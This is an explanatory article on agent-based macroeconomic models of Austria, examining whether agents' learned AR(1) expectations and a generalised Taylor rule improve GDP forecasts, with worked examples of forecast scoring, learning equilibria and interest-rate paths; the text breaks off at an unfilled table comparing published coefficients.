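# Learned expectations and Taylor rules in agent-based macroeconomic models, and whether they improve GDP forecasts

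## Forecasting GDP with simulated households and firms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Central banks and research institutes usually forecast it with statistical models, or with models in which households and firms optimise. Some economists have recently tried agent-based models, computer simulations in which many separate households, firms and other agents follow explicit rules and interact. The simulation calculates totals such as GDP by adding up what the agents do.

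Economists disagree about how much behavioural detail such a simulation needs. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, presented a model of Austria as the first of its kind that can compete with standard models in out-of-sample forecasting, which covers periods whose data were not used to build or estimate the model. Its households and firms predict output and inflation with simple rules that they keep re-estimating (adaptive learning). Its central bank follows a generalised Taylor rule, an estimated formula that sets the interest rate from its own past value, inflation and output growth. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, replied in March 2026 that adaptive learning and the Taylor rule add realism but "do not appear to improve GDP forecast accuracy". Jaraiz based this on DEPLOYERS, a model of about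 2,000 agents that has neither feature, and judged its forecasts for Austria competitive in years without a crisis.

The Austrian model has since become a common starting point. The Bank of Canada, the University of Oxford and Deloitte have each built versions of it. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source rewrite of the model, calls it the base model.

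### One simulated quarter

The base model simulates a whole national economy made up of households, firms, a bank, a central bank, a government, and foreign buyers and sellers. Each simulated person or firm represents a single real one. Poledna and Kaniovski (2026), in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model*, put the count for Austria at about nine million people and 600,000 firms. Each simulation period is one quarter and follows the same sequence.

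Each simulated quarter starts with agents forecasting output and inflation using an AR(1) rule, which predicts a variable from its own last value with one slope and one constant. All households and firms share the same forecast and use it to calculate expected growth and inflation rates. A firm uses these rates to estimate its sales, input costs and profit margin, and then decides how much to make and what to charge. A household uses expected inflation to estimate how much income it will have available to spend. The program also draws the quarter's random shocks at this stage. Some affect the expectations themselves, and others affect exports, imports, government consumption, and euro-area growth and inflation.

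Next, the bank lends to firms at the central bank's rate plus a fixed markup, but only while its own capital and the borrower's debts stay within set limits. Firms then take turns, in random order, to pick workers from the applicants.

Once firms have funds and workers, they produce by combining labour, capital and the products of other industries in fixed proportions, so whichever input runs short limits output. The proportions come from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from other industries and what it sells to them and to final users. In the goods market, the program then reshuffles the buyers and matches them with sellers at random, favouring firms that are large or have low prices. Buyers who find only sold-out sellers leave part of their budget unspent, and firms that attract too few buyers carry over the unsold goods as stock.

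At the end of each quarter, the program updates every agent's income, taxes, deposits, debts and stocks, and firms with negative equity go bankrupt. The modeller can then calculate GDP by adding up production, spending or incomes. The three totals agree because every payment by one agent is a receipt for another.

Events in one quarter carry over into the next. If exports fall, some firms end the quarter with unsold stock. They produce less in the following quarter and lay off workers, who spend less, so other firms lose sales too. To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues simulated twelve quarters 500 times, with fresh random draws each time, and averaged the results. Averaging 400 or 600 simulations gave almost identical results.

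### From general patterns to a particular economy

Macroeconomists had built agent-based models for years without forecasting with them. The economists Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley wrote in 2009 that useful forecasts might be possible in principle, but called the idea "ambitious". The older models were good at reproducing stylised facts, which are patterns that recur across many countries and periods, such as booms and busts, bubbles and crashes, and a population of firms with a few giants and many small ones.

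Poledna and colleagues give several reasons, most of them practical, why older agent-based models could not forecast GDP for a particular country and year, such as Austria in 2011. The models described hypothetical economies. Their builders often chose the number of agents arbitrarily, a simulated period might not correspond to any definite length of time, and there were few data from which to estimate the parameters. Most also needed a "burn-in", a long initial stretch in which the simulation settled down and which the modeller then discarded. Such a model can show that recessions occur and how deep they tend to be, but its simulated periods do not correspond to calendar dates, so there is no GDP figure to check it against.

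The base model starts from national accounts, the official record of a country's production, spending and income. The team took the number of economically inactive people (4,130,385) from the census. They set the income tax rate for the last quarter of 2010 at 21.34 per cent by dividing the taxes households paid by the income taxed. They used input-output tables to set the mix of inputs that each of 62 industries uses. The simulation therefore matches the official figures for GDP, its components and the size of each industry exactly in the starting quarter, and it needs no burn-in. The team repeated this for 39 starting quarters, from the first quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019.

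The team estimated some parameters from time series instead of taking them directly from the accounts. They fitted an AR(1) process each to exports, imports and government consumption, using data since 1997, and estimated the Taylor rule over the same years. The base model therefore contains a fair amount of ordinary time-series statistics alongside its agents, and some of its accuracy may come from those statistics.

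### The rival models

The simplest rival is the AR(1) model, a first-order autoregression. It has the form

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + e(t),

where y is the variable to forecast, a the constant, b the slope and e a random error. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and GDP grew by 0.8 per cent last quarter. The forecast for the next quarter is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 per cent, for the one after it 0.5 per cent, and later forecasts approach the long-run average of 0.4 per cent. The formula is the same kind that agents use inside the base model, but its job is different. As a rival it forecasts GDP growth directly; inside the simulation it only guides decisions, and GDP is whatever those decisions add up to. Forecasters know the AR(1) model as a hard benchmark to beat, for all its simplicity.

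A vector autoregression, or VAR model, predicts several variables together, each from the past values of all of them. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims 1980) proposed it as an alternative to the existing large models, whose equations left variables out on theoretical grounds that Sims found incredible. A VAR model excludes only distant lags in advance, so it has many lag coefficients, and their number grows with the square of the number of variables. Sims's system, with six variables and four quarterly lags, had 144. The Austrian VAR model in the 2023 contest, with eight variables and one lag, had 64 and was first estimated on 53 quarters of data. With so few observations per coefficient, a model easily fits chance patterns in past data and then forecasts poorly.

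Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the standard central-bank tool. Their households and firms choose how much to consume, work, invest and charge so as to do as well as possible over time, while random shocks hit the economy. The modeller then solves for a path on which all these choices are compatible. The version compared with the base model has two regions, Austria and the euro area, and prices and wages that adjust slowly. It follows a 2007 design by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which remains the usual benchmark for forecasting.

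DSGE models typically assume rational expectations, meaning that agents' forecasts are those implied by the true model of the economy. Sargent's *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* separates this into two requirements, that each person acts rationally and that everyone's perceptions of the environment are mutually consistent. Such agents still make mistakes, because nobody foresees the shocks, but their mistakes follow no pattern that they could have exploited. Sargent finds it odd that people inside the model already know the probability distributions that the economist studying them has to estimate from data. He describes an alternative, used in the base model, in which agents "behave like econometricians" and have to learn those distributions. Like a DSGE model, the base model builds totals up from individual decisions, but its agents follow rules of thumb instead of optimising, and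 they know little about the economy around them.

### The wilderness of bounded rationality

Rational expectations leaves a modeller little freedom over how agents forecast, because the rest of the model determines their forecasts. Without that assumption, many forecasting rules look plausible, as do many rules for pricing, hiring and spending. Sargent observes that the researcher then "faces so many choices" about matters that equilibrium theory used to settle. Critics of agent-based models conclude that, with enough rules and parameters, a modeller can make a simulation match almost any pattern in the data, so a match is weak evidence for the model.

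Economists usually call this objection the "wilderness of bounded rationality", where bounded rationality means making decisions with limited knowledge and ability to calculate. They credit the phrase to Sims, but his 1980 article refers to the wilderness of "disequilibrium economics", in which prices adjust slowly, markets fail to clear, and a firm's behaviour depends on which shortages prevail. Sargent applied the image to irrational expectations and bounded rationality. The logic is much the same in both cases, since giving up a strong assumption allows more possibilities than the data can easily rule out.

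Poledna and colleagues accept that reproducing stylised facts is a weak test for this reason. To limit their own freedom, they built the model around public data, kept the behavioural rules simple, and gave agents one forecasting rule whose coefficients must agree with the behaviour of the series it predicts. They also tested the model out of sample. An extra rule with adjustable parameters nearly always improves the fit to the data used for estimation, but it improves forecasts of later quarters only if it has captured something that persists. If it has only fitted noise, it makes those forecasts worse.

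The model appeared after its test decade, 2010 to 2019, had ended, and the method does not prevent a modeller from trying several versions and keeping the one that scores best. The researchers also used revised statistics throughout, including input-output tables that Austria publishes four to five years late. They say they wanted to learn how well the model fits the Austrian economy and left a real-time comparison with other forecasts for later work. Their scores therefore do not show what a forecaster could have achieved in 2010 with the figures then available.

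### How to score a forecast

Forecast accuracy is measured at a particular horizon, the number of periods between the last data point and the period being forecast. The Austrian comparison used horizons of one, two, four, eight and twelve quarters. In a conditional forecast, the model is also given the actual path of some variables in advance, which for Austria were exports, imports and government consumption. This makes GDP much easier to predict, so comparing one model's conditional forecast with another's unconditional forecast would be unfair.

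Two averages of the errors are in common use, and for both of them lower is better. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign of each error and takes the plain average. For the root mean squared error (RMSE), one squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |forecast − actual|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (forecast − actual)²]

Here n is the number of forecasts. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the two measures can rank the same forecasters differently. The invented figures below show quarterly GDP growth in per cent, with errors in percentage points.

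| Quarter | Actual | Forecast by A | Error of A | Forecast by B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.4 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| **MAE** | | | **0.30** | | **0.25** |
| **RMSE** | | | **0.30** | | **0.45** |

Forecaster B is almost perfect in ordinary quarters but misses the downturn entirely. B has the lower MAE, but A has a much lower RMSE because squaring the errors gives B's one large error more weight.

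The Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether A's lower RMSE could be due to chance, using the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors in each quarter. B's squared error minus A's is −0.09, −0.08, +0.72 and −0.09, which averages 0.115. The test divides this average by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. The standard error is about 0.20, so the result is 0.57. With four observations, this gives a p-value of about 0.6, meaning that if the two forecasters were equally good, an average difference at least this large would still appear roughly six times in ten. At longer horizons, successive errors overlap and tend to resemble each other, so the test needs a correction, which the Austrian study applied.

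A high p-value may only mean that there were too few forecasts to tell two forecasters apart, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. Jaraiz makes this point about a comparison based on five years. The same caution applies to the claim that the base model "can compete" with the benchmarks. For Austrian GDP, this means only that the tests found no statistically significant difference between them.

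### Three questions that often run together

Debates about learned expectations and Taylor rules tend to merge the questions of whether a rule describes how people or central banks behave, whether the whole model forecasts well, and whether the rule is the reason it does.

Experiments and surveys provide evidence about behaviour, while forecast contests test the whole model, and good results in one need not mean good results in the other. Sims argued in 1980 that large models resting on false restrictions can still be useful for forecasting. A restriction leaves the modeller less to estimate, and the gain in precision can outweigh the error the restriction introduces. So an unrealistic rule may not harm a forecast. A realistic rule may also fail to improve one, for instance if the variable it governs has little effect on GDP within a year or two.

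Jaraiz and the Austrian team disagree about whether a particular rule is responsible for a model's accuracy, which is harder to determine. Jaraiz compares two models that share a 64-industry structure and fixed production recipes, finds their forecasts similarly competitive, and concludes that the input-output table is responsible for the accuracy. But besides expectations and monetary policy, the models also differ in pricing and initial conditions, and one has several thousand times as many agents as the other. Learned expectations could be improving the base model's forecasts while some other feature worsens them by about the same amount, which would also produce similar scores.

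A modeller can avoid this difficulty by comparing two versions of one model that differ in a single rule, scoring both on the same quarters. Any reliable difference in the errors is then due to that rule, at least within that model and for those years. The software by Meligrana and colleagues makes such tests fairly easy to set up, because a user can replace chosen rules and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged.

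## How the agents form expectations with AR(1) rules

Households and firms in the base model form all their expectations with two short equations, one for output and one for inflation. Any test of the expectation rule has to start from the exact form of these equations, which Poledna and colleagues give in the appendix to the 2019 working paper version of their study.

### The two equations

With the letters changed to match the AR(1) formula given earlier, the equation for output is

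log Yᵉ(t) = a + b·log Y(t−1) + e(t)

Here Y(t−1) is the total output of all firms last quarter, Yᵉ(t) is the output that agents expect this quarter, and e(t) is a random shock. Total output includes the goods that firms sell to one another, so it is larger than GDP. Expected growth follows directly:

γᵉ(t) = Yᵉ(t) / Y(t−1) − 1

The equation for inflation has the same shape, with its own coefficients and its own shock:

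log(1 + πᵉ(t)) = a′ + b′·π(t−1) + e′(t)

Inflation π(t) is log[P(t)/P(t−1)], where P is the average price that firms charge, weighted by how much each of them produces.

Every quarter, agents estimate the coefficients by regression, fitting a straight line through all the pairs of successive values observed so far. The observations are official statistics up to the starting quarter and simulated values after it, so the agents gradually learn from an economy that their own decisions have shaped.

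The output equation uses the level of output, not its growth rate. Poledna and colleagues chose this form so that they could estimate from the data how persistent output is. A rise or fall in output is permanent if b equals 1, while output tends to return to a fixed level if b is below 1.

All agents share the same forecast, including its random shock, so their mistakes do not average out within a simulation. The shock averages out only over many simulations.

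The AR(1) rule predicts output from past output alone, although exports or interest rates might help, and it assumes a linear relationship. Poledna and colleagues accept that the rule is misspecified but defend it as the simplest choice that still has empirical support. They compare it with the approach in the US Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, where expectations can come from a small VAR model.

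### From a forecast to output, prices and spending

Each firm starts from last quarter's demand for its own product and scales it up by the growth it expects for the whole economy:

planned output(t) = demand(t−1) × (1 + γᵉ(t))

A firm that faced demand for 1,000 units and expects growth of 0.5 per cent therefore plans to make 1,005. This plan determines most of its other decisions. The firm divides 1,005 by its usual output per worker to decide how many people to employ. It buys materials in proportion and orders enough capital goods to offset the wear from making 1,005 units.

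Actual output can fall short of the plan, because it is the smallest of four quantities:

output(t) = min(planned output, limit set by materials, limit set by labour, limit set by capital)

Firms can use only the materials and capital left from the previous quarter, since new purchases arrive too late. Labour is more flexible, as employees can work up to 150 per cent of a full-time job. If the firm in the example has materials for only 990 units, it makes 990.

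To set its price, a firm adds up its labour, material and capital costs per unit, taxes, and a target profit margin, all at last quarter's prices. It then multiplies the total by 1 + πᵉ(t). If the items add up to €20 and the firm expects inflation of 0.5 per cent, it charges €20.10. The formula does not include how well the product is selling, so a firm with unsold goods does not cut its price to clear them.

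Households use expected inflation to work out their income in money terms. For example, a worker whose wage and benefits after tax come to €6,000 at last quarter's prices expects €6,030 if expected inflation is 0.5 per cent. In the Austrian setting, households plan to spend 93.94 per cent of this income on consumption, so the worker budgets about €5,665, including value-added tax. If prices then rise faster than expected, the worker can buy less than planned with that budget.

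Expected growth also affects households through benefits and dividends. The government raises pensions and other benefits in line with expected growth. Firm owners expect last quarter's profits to grow with both output and prices, and they plan to spend part of the resulting dividends. Firms project their own profits in the same way to judge how much they need to borrow.

### Behavioural learning equilibrium

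Agents using an AR(1) rule still need coefficients, and a modeller free to choose them would again face the problem that bounded rationality allows too many possible rules. Poledna and colleagues instead use the data to set the coefficients, following an idea from *Behavioral learning equilibria* (Hommes and Zhu, 2014). Cars Hommes also co-authored the Austrian study. *From self-fulfilling mistakes to behavioral learning equilibria* (Hommes, 2017) explains the idea with worked examples.

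Suppose that people forecast some variable x, such as a price, with the rule

xᵉ(t) = m + b·[x(t−1) − m]

This is the AR(1) rule written differently, with m for the average that people assume and a = m(1 − b). A value of 0.5 for b means that they expect half of any gap between x and its average to remain after one period. Their forecasts influence their decisions, and their decisions influence x. A behavioural learning equilibrium is a state in which two conditions hold:

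- the actual long-run average of x equals m;
- the actual correlation between x in one period and x in the period before, its first-order autocorrelation, equals b.

Hommes illustrates this with a share price. Today's price depends on the dividend and on the price traders expect next period. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and dividends have an autocorrelation of 0.9. Under rational expectations, traders know how dividends behave and how they affect the price, and the price also has an autocorrelation of 0.9.

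Now let traders forecast the price from its own past, without looking at dividends. If they assume an autocorrelation of b, the actual one is

F(b) = (b² + Rρ) / (ρb² + R), with R = 1.05 and ρ = 0.9.

Traders who assume the price has an autocorrelation of 0.9 are wrong, because their forecasts keep the price close to its previous value and raise the actual autocorrelation to 0.987. If they notice this and switch to 0.987, the actual autocorrelation rises again, to 0.996. The adjustment ends at about 0.997, where the assumed and actual autocorrelations are equal. The price is then right on average, but its variance is about two and a half times as large as under rational expectations.

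The example shows how a behavioural learning equilibrium differs from rational expectations. A rational forecast is the true expected value, given everything people know about the economy. In a behavioural learning equilibrium, people use the best straight-line forecast from one past value, in an economy that their forecasts have altered. Poledna and colleagues call this an approximate rational expectations equilibrium and say its forecast errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. The two conditions ensure that errors average zero, but successive errors are uncorrelated only if the correlation between values two periods apart also equals b², which neither condition requires.

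Agents can also fail to notice that their rule is badly wrong. Hommes describes a simulated fish market in which the price follows a chaotic path with added noise. Agents who believe the price follows an AR(1) process settle on an average of about 5,400 and a slope of about −0.87. Their forecast errors show no correlation over time, and a standard test does not reject their belief at the 10 per cent level.

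A model may also have several equilibria. In a small model of inflation, Hommes finds three, with autocorrelations of about 0.31, 0.74 and 0.996, whereas rational expectations would give 0.865. The middle one is unstable. When inflation starts at 2.8 per cent, just under its average of 3 per cent, agents learn the low value, and when it starts at 10 per cent, they learn the high one. Economies with the same structure can therefore end up with very different inflation, depending on where inflation started.

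To reach an equilibrium, agents in these examples estimate m by the average of all past values and b by the sample autocorrelation:

m(t) = [x(0) + x(1) + … + x(t)] / (t + 1)

b(t) = Σ [x(i) − m(t)]·[x(i+1) − m(t)] / Σ [x(i) − m(t)]²

The numerator sums over all successive pairs and the denominator over all values. Hommes finds this behaviour plausible because a person could roughly guess both parameters by looking at a chart, and because many participants in laboratory experiments forecast with similarly simple rules.

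The theory fits a twelve-quarter GDP forecast less well because learning can be very slow. In the inflation example, Hommes shows the estimate of b approaching 0.31 over 10,000 periods, which would be 2,500 years if each period were a quarter. An Austrian forecast adds at most twelve simulated quarters to the historical data, so the agents' coefficients will mostly reflect that data. Poledna and colleagues say only that the simulated economy tends towards such an equilibrium and may not be in one.

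Growing output is another difficulty, because it has no fixed average for agents to learn. A least-squares regression chooses the line with the smallest squared errors. If output has risen by exactly 0.5 per cent in each of 56 quarters, the regression finds a slope of exactly 1 and correctly predicts another rise of 0.5 per cent. The sample autocorrelation of the same series is only 0.946, because the calculation is based on deviations from an average, as if output would return to it. An agent using it would predict a fall of 0.7 per cent. The equations in the working paper use a regression, and Meligrana and colleagues report that the software estimates expected GDP and inflation with a singular value decomposition, a standard technique for solving least-squares problems. The program therefore appears to avoid this error, but its learning method then differs slightly from the one in the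 theory.

### When growth forecasts fulfil themselves

If the slope b equals 1 and no shock occurs, the output equation becomes

log Yᵉ(t) = a + log Y(t−1)

Expected growth is then roughly a, whatever the level of output. If a is 0.005, every firm plans to produce 0.5 per cent more than last quarter's demand, and hires people and buys materials to match. If firms find the inputs and buyers for the extra goods, output grows by 0.5 per cent. The new observation lies on the agents' fitted line, so re-estimating the coefficients doesn't change them, and the agents expect 0.5 per cent growth again.

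The same would have happened with 0.2 per cent. Expecting any moderate growth rate is self-fulfilling in this way, so the economy has many possible steady growth paths, and past data determine which one it follows. Poledna and colleagues report that the learned slope is usually close to 1 and that the simulated economy follows such paths temporarily. They write that trend growth over two to three years comes from agents' expectations and their reactions to shocks and fluctuations.

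The AR(1) rule adds some psychological realism, but it matters more for GDP forecasts because it supplies a large part of the growth in the simulation. A modeller who removed it would have to add another source of growth.

Shortages of inputs interrupt the process. The number of economically active people is fixed, at 4,729,215 in the Austrian settings for late 2010, so hiring must slow once firms have employed most of those looking for work. A firm that cannot get a loan may also be unable to carry out its plans. Capital limits growth too, because firms order only enough capital goods to replace expected wear. A firm that carries out its plan in full ends the quarter with as much capital as it started with, so its output can keep growing only while it has spare capacity. These limits may not bind in a three-year forecast, but they prevent expectations alone from sustaining growth for decades.

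Demand also has to grow as fast as firms expect. Exports and government consumption do not depend on Austrian firms' expectations. If they grow more slowly, firms cut production, and the lower output enters the agents' later regressions.

### Why expected growth fades

In practice the estimated slope is rarely exactly 1, and small differences matter a great deal. The agents' coefficients change every quarter, but the base model also contains an equation of the same form for euro-area GDP, with coefficients that stay fixed during a forecast. For the fourth quarter of 2010, Poledna and colleagues give a slope of 0.9673 and a constant of 0.4817. Ignoring shocks, expected growth in logs is

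0.4817 − (1 − 0.9673) × log Y = 0.4817 − 0.0327 × log Y

This gives 0.26 per cent a quarter at a log output of 14.65, 0.10 per cent at 14.70, and zero near 14.73. If output is in millions of euros, these levels correspond to about €2.30 trillion, €2.42 trillion and €2.50 trillion a quarter.

Readers who repeat the calculation should keep every decimal of the slope, because it multiplies a number close to 15 and a tiny change in it has a large effect on expected growth. The table shows expected quarterly growth for the published slope and for the lowest and highest slopes that round to it.

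| Log output | Slope 0.96725 | Slope 0.9673 | Slope 0.96735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.60 | 0.36% | 0.43% | 0.50% |
| 14.65 | 0.19% | 0.26% | 0.34% |
| 14.70 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 14.73 | −0.07% | 0.00% | 0.08% |

Rounding to four decimals therefore makes growth uncertain by about 0.07 percentage points either way. With the constant unchanged, rounding the slope to 0.97 would give growth of more than 4 per cent a quarter at 14.65, and rounding it to 0.967 would give a decline.

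In each column, expected growth falls as output rises. An economy that starts at 14.65 and follows the published equation grows by 0.26 per cent in the first quarter and 0.18 per cent in the twelfth. It grows by 2.7 per cent over three years, whereas it would have grown by 3.2 per cent at the initial rate. Agents who use such a rule become more cautious during a long expansion, although the line changes as it is re-estimated on new data.

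After a slump, the same rule makes agents expect faster growth. If output drops by about 5 per cent, so that its log falls from 14.70 to 14.65, expected growth rises from 0.10 to 0.26 per cent. Firms expect a recovery, but they plan to produce less than before the slump because they start from their own reduced demand.

Inflation can be much less persistent than output. The published equation for euro-area inflation has a slope of 0.3834 and a constant of 0.0026. After a quarter with inflation of 1 per cent, it predicts 0.64, 0.51 and 0.45 per cent for the next three quarters, approaching its long-run average of 0.42 per cent. Poledna and colleagues describe the slopes for both variables that agents forecast as close to 1. If Austrian inflation behaved like euro-area inflation, that description would be accurate only for output.

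### Estimating a slope from 56 quarters

Poledna and colleagues estimated the published coefficients on 56 quarters of data, from the first quarter of 1997 to the fourth quarter of 2010. In a sample this short, a regression tends to underestimate a slope close to 1 because it has to estimate the average from the same data. When a persistent series rises for several years, the sample average rises too, so the series appears to have stayed closer to its average, and returned to it more readily, than it really did.

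For a series that fluctuates around a constant average, a standard approximation for the error is

average estimate − true slope ≈ −(1 + 3b) / n

where b is the true slope and n the number of observations. With b close to 1 and n equal to 56, the error is about −4/56, or −0.07. A true slope of 0.99 would on average produce an estimate of about 0.92.

Unlike such a series, output also grows. A steady upward trend gives the regression far more information about the slope, which reduces the bias. For example, if output has a true slope of 1, grows by 0.4 per cent a quarter on average and receives shocks with a standard deviation of 0.6 per cent, the bias over 56 quarters is about 0.004. So the formula probably overstates the bias for GDP by a wide margin, and suits inflation better.

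However, even a small error in the slope can matter. A regression line passes through the average of the data, so it predicts average growth when output is at its average level. After 56 quarters of 0.4 per cent growth, output is about 11 per cent above that level. For every 0.01 that the slope is too low, expected growth is then about 0.11 percentage points per quarter too low, which is more than 25 per cent of the true rate. The bias of 0.004 would reduce expected growth by about 0.04 points.

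The years in the sample probably matter more than the bias. The 1997–2010 sample includes the 2008–2009 recession, when output fell from a high level. A regression on data with strong growth at low output and a sharp fall at high output will fit a slope below 1, as if high output itself held back growth. The estimate of 0.9673 may largely reflect the recession. Agents who learned from these years would start the following decade with low expectations for growth and need many quarters of new data to revise them.

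### Other versions of the rule

Meligrana and colleagues supply a version of the base model called ModelGR, in which the AR(1) rule applies to growth rates:

g(t) = a + b·g(t−1) + e(t)

X(t) = X(t−1) × [1 + g(t)]

Here g is the growth rate of a variable X. Expected growth now returns to a constant average, a/(1 − b), no matter how high output has risen, so it no longer declines during a long expansion.

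The two rules also produce very different forecasts after a slump. With the constant of 0.2 and slope of 0.5 from the earlier AR(1) example, a 5 per cent fall in output leads agents to forecast growth of −2.3, −0.95 and −0.28 per cent in the next three quarters. They expect output to keep falling for a while and the loss never to be recovered. Under the log-level rule, as the euro-area example showed, they expect faster growth straight away.

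In ModelGR, Meligrana and colleagues changed the agents' expectations and also switched the equations for government consumption and foreign trade to growth rates. Any difference in GDP forecast accuracy between ModelGR and the base model could therefore come from either the expectations or these equations.

Meligrana and colleagues' version of CANVAS, the Bank of Canada's extension, has an option to smooth inflation expectations with an exponential moving average. The smoothing factor sets how much past values count. At 0 there is no smoothing, as in the original CANVAS. At 0.5, a typical value, the newest figure has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. With smoothing, one quarter of unusual inflation changes expectations less, but its effect lasts longer. Meligrana and colleagues added this option, and another that lets only some firms change their prices each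 quarter, to keep simulations of around 100 quarters stable, not to forecast GDP over one to three years.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, changed more of the scheme. Their model keeps the AR(1) rule in log levels and re-estimates it every quarter, using official data from 2000 onwards and then the simulated data that extend them. It has no random shock to expectations, so repeated simulations differ only through random matching, such as that of buyers with sellers and workers with firms. Agents forecast output for each of 18 sectors and for the whole economy, and make separate forecasts of producer prices, consumer prices, house prices and rents.

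A firm in this model predicts demand from the growth forecast for its own sector:

expected demand(t) = demand(t−1) × (1 + sector growth) × (1 + φ·firm's own growth)

The factor φ turns on or off a firm-specific forecast taken from CANVAS. The price equation has similar switches for the firm's own demand and costs. Wiese and colleagues tried all eight combinations of the three switches, using data from 1990 to early 2013. For each of the 38 countries, they ended up with all three off, so firms in the calibrated model rely only on shared forecasts.

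Firms in this model also allow for shortages when they plan. Suppose a firm expects demand for 1,005 units but has enough workers for only 905. A weight determines how far it lowers its plan, from 0 (it ignores the shortage) to 1 (it cuts the plan to 905). Using one of their two methods, Wiese and colleagues estimated an average weight of 0.54 for labour, which would give a plan of about 951. The average weight is 0.56 for capital and small for materials.

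With the switches off, each firm raises its last price by the expected rate of producer-price inflation. Domestic prices then follow the AR(1) forecast almost automatically, and simulated producer prices can differ from it mainly because of import prices and changes in how much each firm produces. If this version forecast inflation well, much of its accuracy would come from the time-series equation and rather little from how firms compete.

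## How the generalised Taylor rule sets the interest rate

Expected growth directly affects how much each firm plans to produce. In the base model, a second behavioural rule, the generalised Taylor rule, sets the interest rate, which affects GDP less directly, mainly through the interest that firms pay on their loans. Jaraiz doubts that either rule improves GDP forecasts, and the model's equations already suggest that the Taylor rule's effect should be small.

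### From Taylor's rule to the generalised form

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a formula that closely matched the US Federal Reserve's recent decisions. Raffinot, in *Interest-Rates-Free Monetary Policy Rule*, describes it as a common yardstick for judging monetary policy. In annual percentages, it is

interest rate = 2 + 2 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the equilibrium real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, and the second is the inflation target. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its estimated potential. When inflation is on target and the output gap is zero, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 3 per cent and the gap stays at zero, it gives 5.5 per cent.

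The base model uses a longer formula, which Poledna and colleagues print in the appendix to their working paper. With simpler letters, it is

r(t) = max{0, s·r(t−1) + (1 − s)·[r* + π* + u·(π(t) − π*) + v·g(t)]}

Here r(t) is this quarter's interest rate, π(t) is euro-area inflation and g(t) is euro-area GDP growth. The part in square brackets is a target rate similar to Taylor's, where r* is the equilibrium real rate, π* is the inflation target, and u and v are the weights on inflation and growth. The new interest rate is a weighted average of last quarter's rate and this target, and the smoothing coefficient s determines the weight on last quarter's rate. The maximum keeps the result from falling below zero.

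The rule is more general than Taylor's because it includes the previous interest rate and takes its weights from data. It also replaces the output gap with growth, which can change the result considerably. Suppose output is 5 per cent below potential after a recession but growing by 1 per cent a quarter. Taylor's formula lowers the interest rate by 2.5 percentage points because of the gap, whereas a growth rule raises its target rate because the economy is growing.

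One reason to avoid the output gap is that nobody can observe potential output. In *Complexity and Monetary Policy*, Orphanides and Wieland document substantial errors in measuring the gap for the euro area. Poledna and colleagues instead cite evidence and statements by leading central bankers, which imply that the gap has little influence on the European Central Bank (ECB). They take the evidence, and the growth form of the rule, from an ECB working paper, *Towards a robust monetary policy rule for the euro area* (Blattner and Margaritov, 2010). Blattner and Margaritov estimated 3,330 policy rules using the figures available to the ECB at the time of each decision. They concluded that the ECB reacts to a mixture of information about the current and future economy. An equation with two current indicators therefore considerably simplifies what the ECB does.

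### A worked example

For the fourth quarter of 2010, Poledna and colleagues give a smoothing coefficient of 0.9263, an equilibrium real rate of −0.0034, an inflation target of 0.005, an inflation weight of 0.3214 and a growth weight of 1.2994. All rates are per quarter, so the target of 0.005 corresponds to the ECB's 2 per cent a year. Suppose last quarter's interest rate was 0.0025, inflation is on target and the euro area grows by 0.4 per cent. Then

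target rate = −0.0034 + 0.005 + 0.3214 × 0 + 1.2994 × 0.004 = 0.0068

new rate = 0.9263 × 0.0025 + 0.0737 × 0.0068 = 0.0028

In annual terms, the interest rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, although the target is 2.7 per cent. The rate moves only about 7 per cent of the remaining distance to the target each quarter, so it takes nine quarters to get halfway. The table shows its path if growth and inflation stay the same.

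| Quarters ahead | Rate per quarter | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.36% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.51% | 2.0% |

A deep recession lowers the rate faster because it moves the target much further below the current rate. If the euro area shrinks by 1 per cent a quarter instead, the quarterly rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15 per cent, then to 0.05 per cent, and reaches the floor of zero in the third quarter.

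In a growth rule, r* is only part of the equilibrium real rate, so a negative r* does not mean that the whole rate is negative. With inflation on target and steady growth of 0.4 per cent, the growth term adds 0.0052, which brings the real rate implied by the rule to about 0.0018 a quarter, or 0.7 per cent a year.

The model uses the three-month Euribor, an interbank rate, as its policy rate. The euro area went back into recession in late 2011, and by the end of 2013 the Euribor was below 0.3 per cent a year. It turned negative in 2015, which a rule with a floor at zero cannot reproduce.

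### Where the coefficients come from

Poledna and colleagues estimate the rule by regressing the three-month Euribor on its own previous value, euro-area inflation and euro-area growth. The coefficients on inflation and growth measure their immediate effects on the interest rate, and dividing these coefficients by 1 − s gives the weights u and v. The data start in 1997, two years before the ECB took charge of monetary policy.

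When s is close to 1, this division makes the weights extremely unstable. The working paper and the published article both give coefficients for the fourth quarter of 2010, but the two sets differ greatly. The last two rows of the table show how much the interest rate rises in the same quarter if inflation or growth is one percentage point higher.

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
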